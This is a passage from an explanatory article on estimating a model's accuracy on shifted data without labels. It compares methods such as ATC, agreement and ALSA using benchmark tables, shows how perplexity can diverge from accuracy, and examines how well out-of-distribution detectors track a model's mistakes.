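Each method depends on an assumption about how the data changed. ATC assumes that a model's confidence is still related to its mistakes in the same way, and the agreement method assumes that models don't start making the same mistakes. Unlabelled data can't confirm either assumption, though knowing what caused the shift can make one of them plausible.

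### How large are the errors?

*ODP-Bench* compared ten methods on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each test set, it reports the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies:

| New data | ATC | Agreement | Methods (of ten) above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Photographs with new kinds of background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
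| ImageNet-V2, re-collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Camera traps at new sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Celebrity photographs, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly tested them on. On the tissue slides, agreement tended to rank the better models lower. The last two rows are an unusually harsh test because every picture in them has the same correct label, whereas few hospitals receive only ill patients. They still show how confidence can mislead, since models trained mainly on blond women and dark-haired men tend to label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence.

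These rank correlations don't show how far off the estimates are. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, report errors in percentage points. Their method uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. This conversion discards information, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of labelled cases from the original data. Training gives each anchor a positive or negative influence that fades with distance, so that the total influence on a case predicts whether the model's answer is right. The estimated accuracy is the average of these predictions over the new cases. If a case is too far from every anchor, ALSA treats the answer as a guess. The table gives average errors for ATC, for COT, which compares the distribution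 of predicted labels with that of the original labels, and for ALSA:

| New data | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, re-collected photographs | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects from a different source | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

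ALSA isn't the best method in every row, but Liu and colleagues point out that it was never off by more than 10 points, while each rival was on at least one dataset. Avoiding large errors matters more than a small advantage in easy cases, because a hospital can't tell beforehand which row its own data will resemble.

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from n randomly chosen labelled cases is off by about 37/√n points on average. ATC's error on ImageNet-V2 is as small as the error from labelling about 2,400 pictures, so using it there would save a lot of labelling. ALSA's error on the office objects is no smaller than the error from labelling 22. A hospital that can get reliable diagnoses for a few dozen of its own patients, chosen at random, should do so, because an estimate from such a sample requires no assumption about the shift.

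### Confidence and correctness can part

People who test language models on new text often use perplexity, which is lower, and so better, when a model gave more probability to the words that actually came next. The text itself contains the correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity can improve while the predictions get worse.

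They consider a model that chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence c, and is right in a share a of cases. The logarithm of its perplexity is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.551. One that is right only 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.500. Lower is better, so someone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. The more accurate model scores worse because its confidence was too low for its accuracy.

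The researchers also trained a small network to tell whether a string of up to 16 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, saving a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, versions with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. Veličković and colleagues found that the familiar link between perplexity and accuracy can disappear, not that confident models are worse on new data. The task was also deliberately artificial.

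### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Accuracy estimates cover a whole batch of inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those beyond a threshold for a person to check. Many researchers have assumed that more accurate models make better detectors.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this with 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They combined each version with 21 detectors and measured how well these distinguished ImageNet pictures from pictures of other things. Up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the standard version, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, which is so close to zero that it is better evidence that detection stops improving than that it gets worse. Some modern training methods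 pack the representations of different pictures closer together, which makes unfamiliar ones harder to separate.

A detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs may also fail to recognise mistakes. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, had an AUC of about 0.90 for distinguishing new kinds of picture from familiar ones. Its AUC was only 0.50, no better than chance, for distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar pictures, where plain confidence scored 0.85. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the best detector depended on how the model was trained, so a detector's track record may not apply to a retrained model.

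Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, compared flags with accuracy directly. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of object, with heavy random noise added. Their detector flagged an image if its representation was further from the nearest training example than 99% of the training images were from theirs. One of the networks gave these results:

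| Radar images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3% | 93.7% |
| Simulated, without noise | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Real, from similar angles | 30.3% | 79.9% |
| Real, from a steeper angle (114 images) | 88.6% | 67.5% |

The network classified the noise-free images almost as well as its training data, even though the detector flagged nearly all of them. It did much worse on the real images from similar angles, which the detector flagged only a third as often. The opposite mismatch, where the detector flags little but the network is often wrong, is more dangerous. A detector that relied on the grass feature would flag almost nothing at the zoo, where the grass rule is usually wrong.

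Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector can't replace measuring accuracy. That is right for comparing whole sets of images, but the flags were informative within one set. Among the real images from similar angles, the network was wrong about 31% of the flagged ones and 15% of the others. A hospital could use flags like these to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. To estimate the model's accuracy, the hospital would still need diagnoses for a random sample of scans, because the flagged scans alone would make the model look worse than it is.
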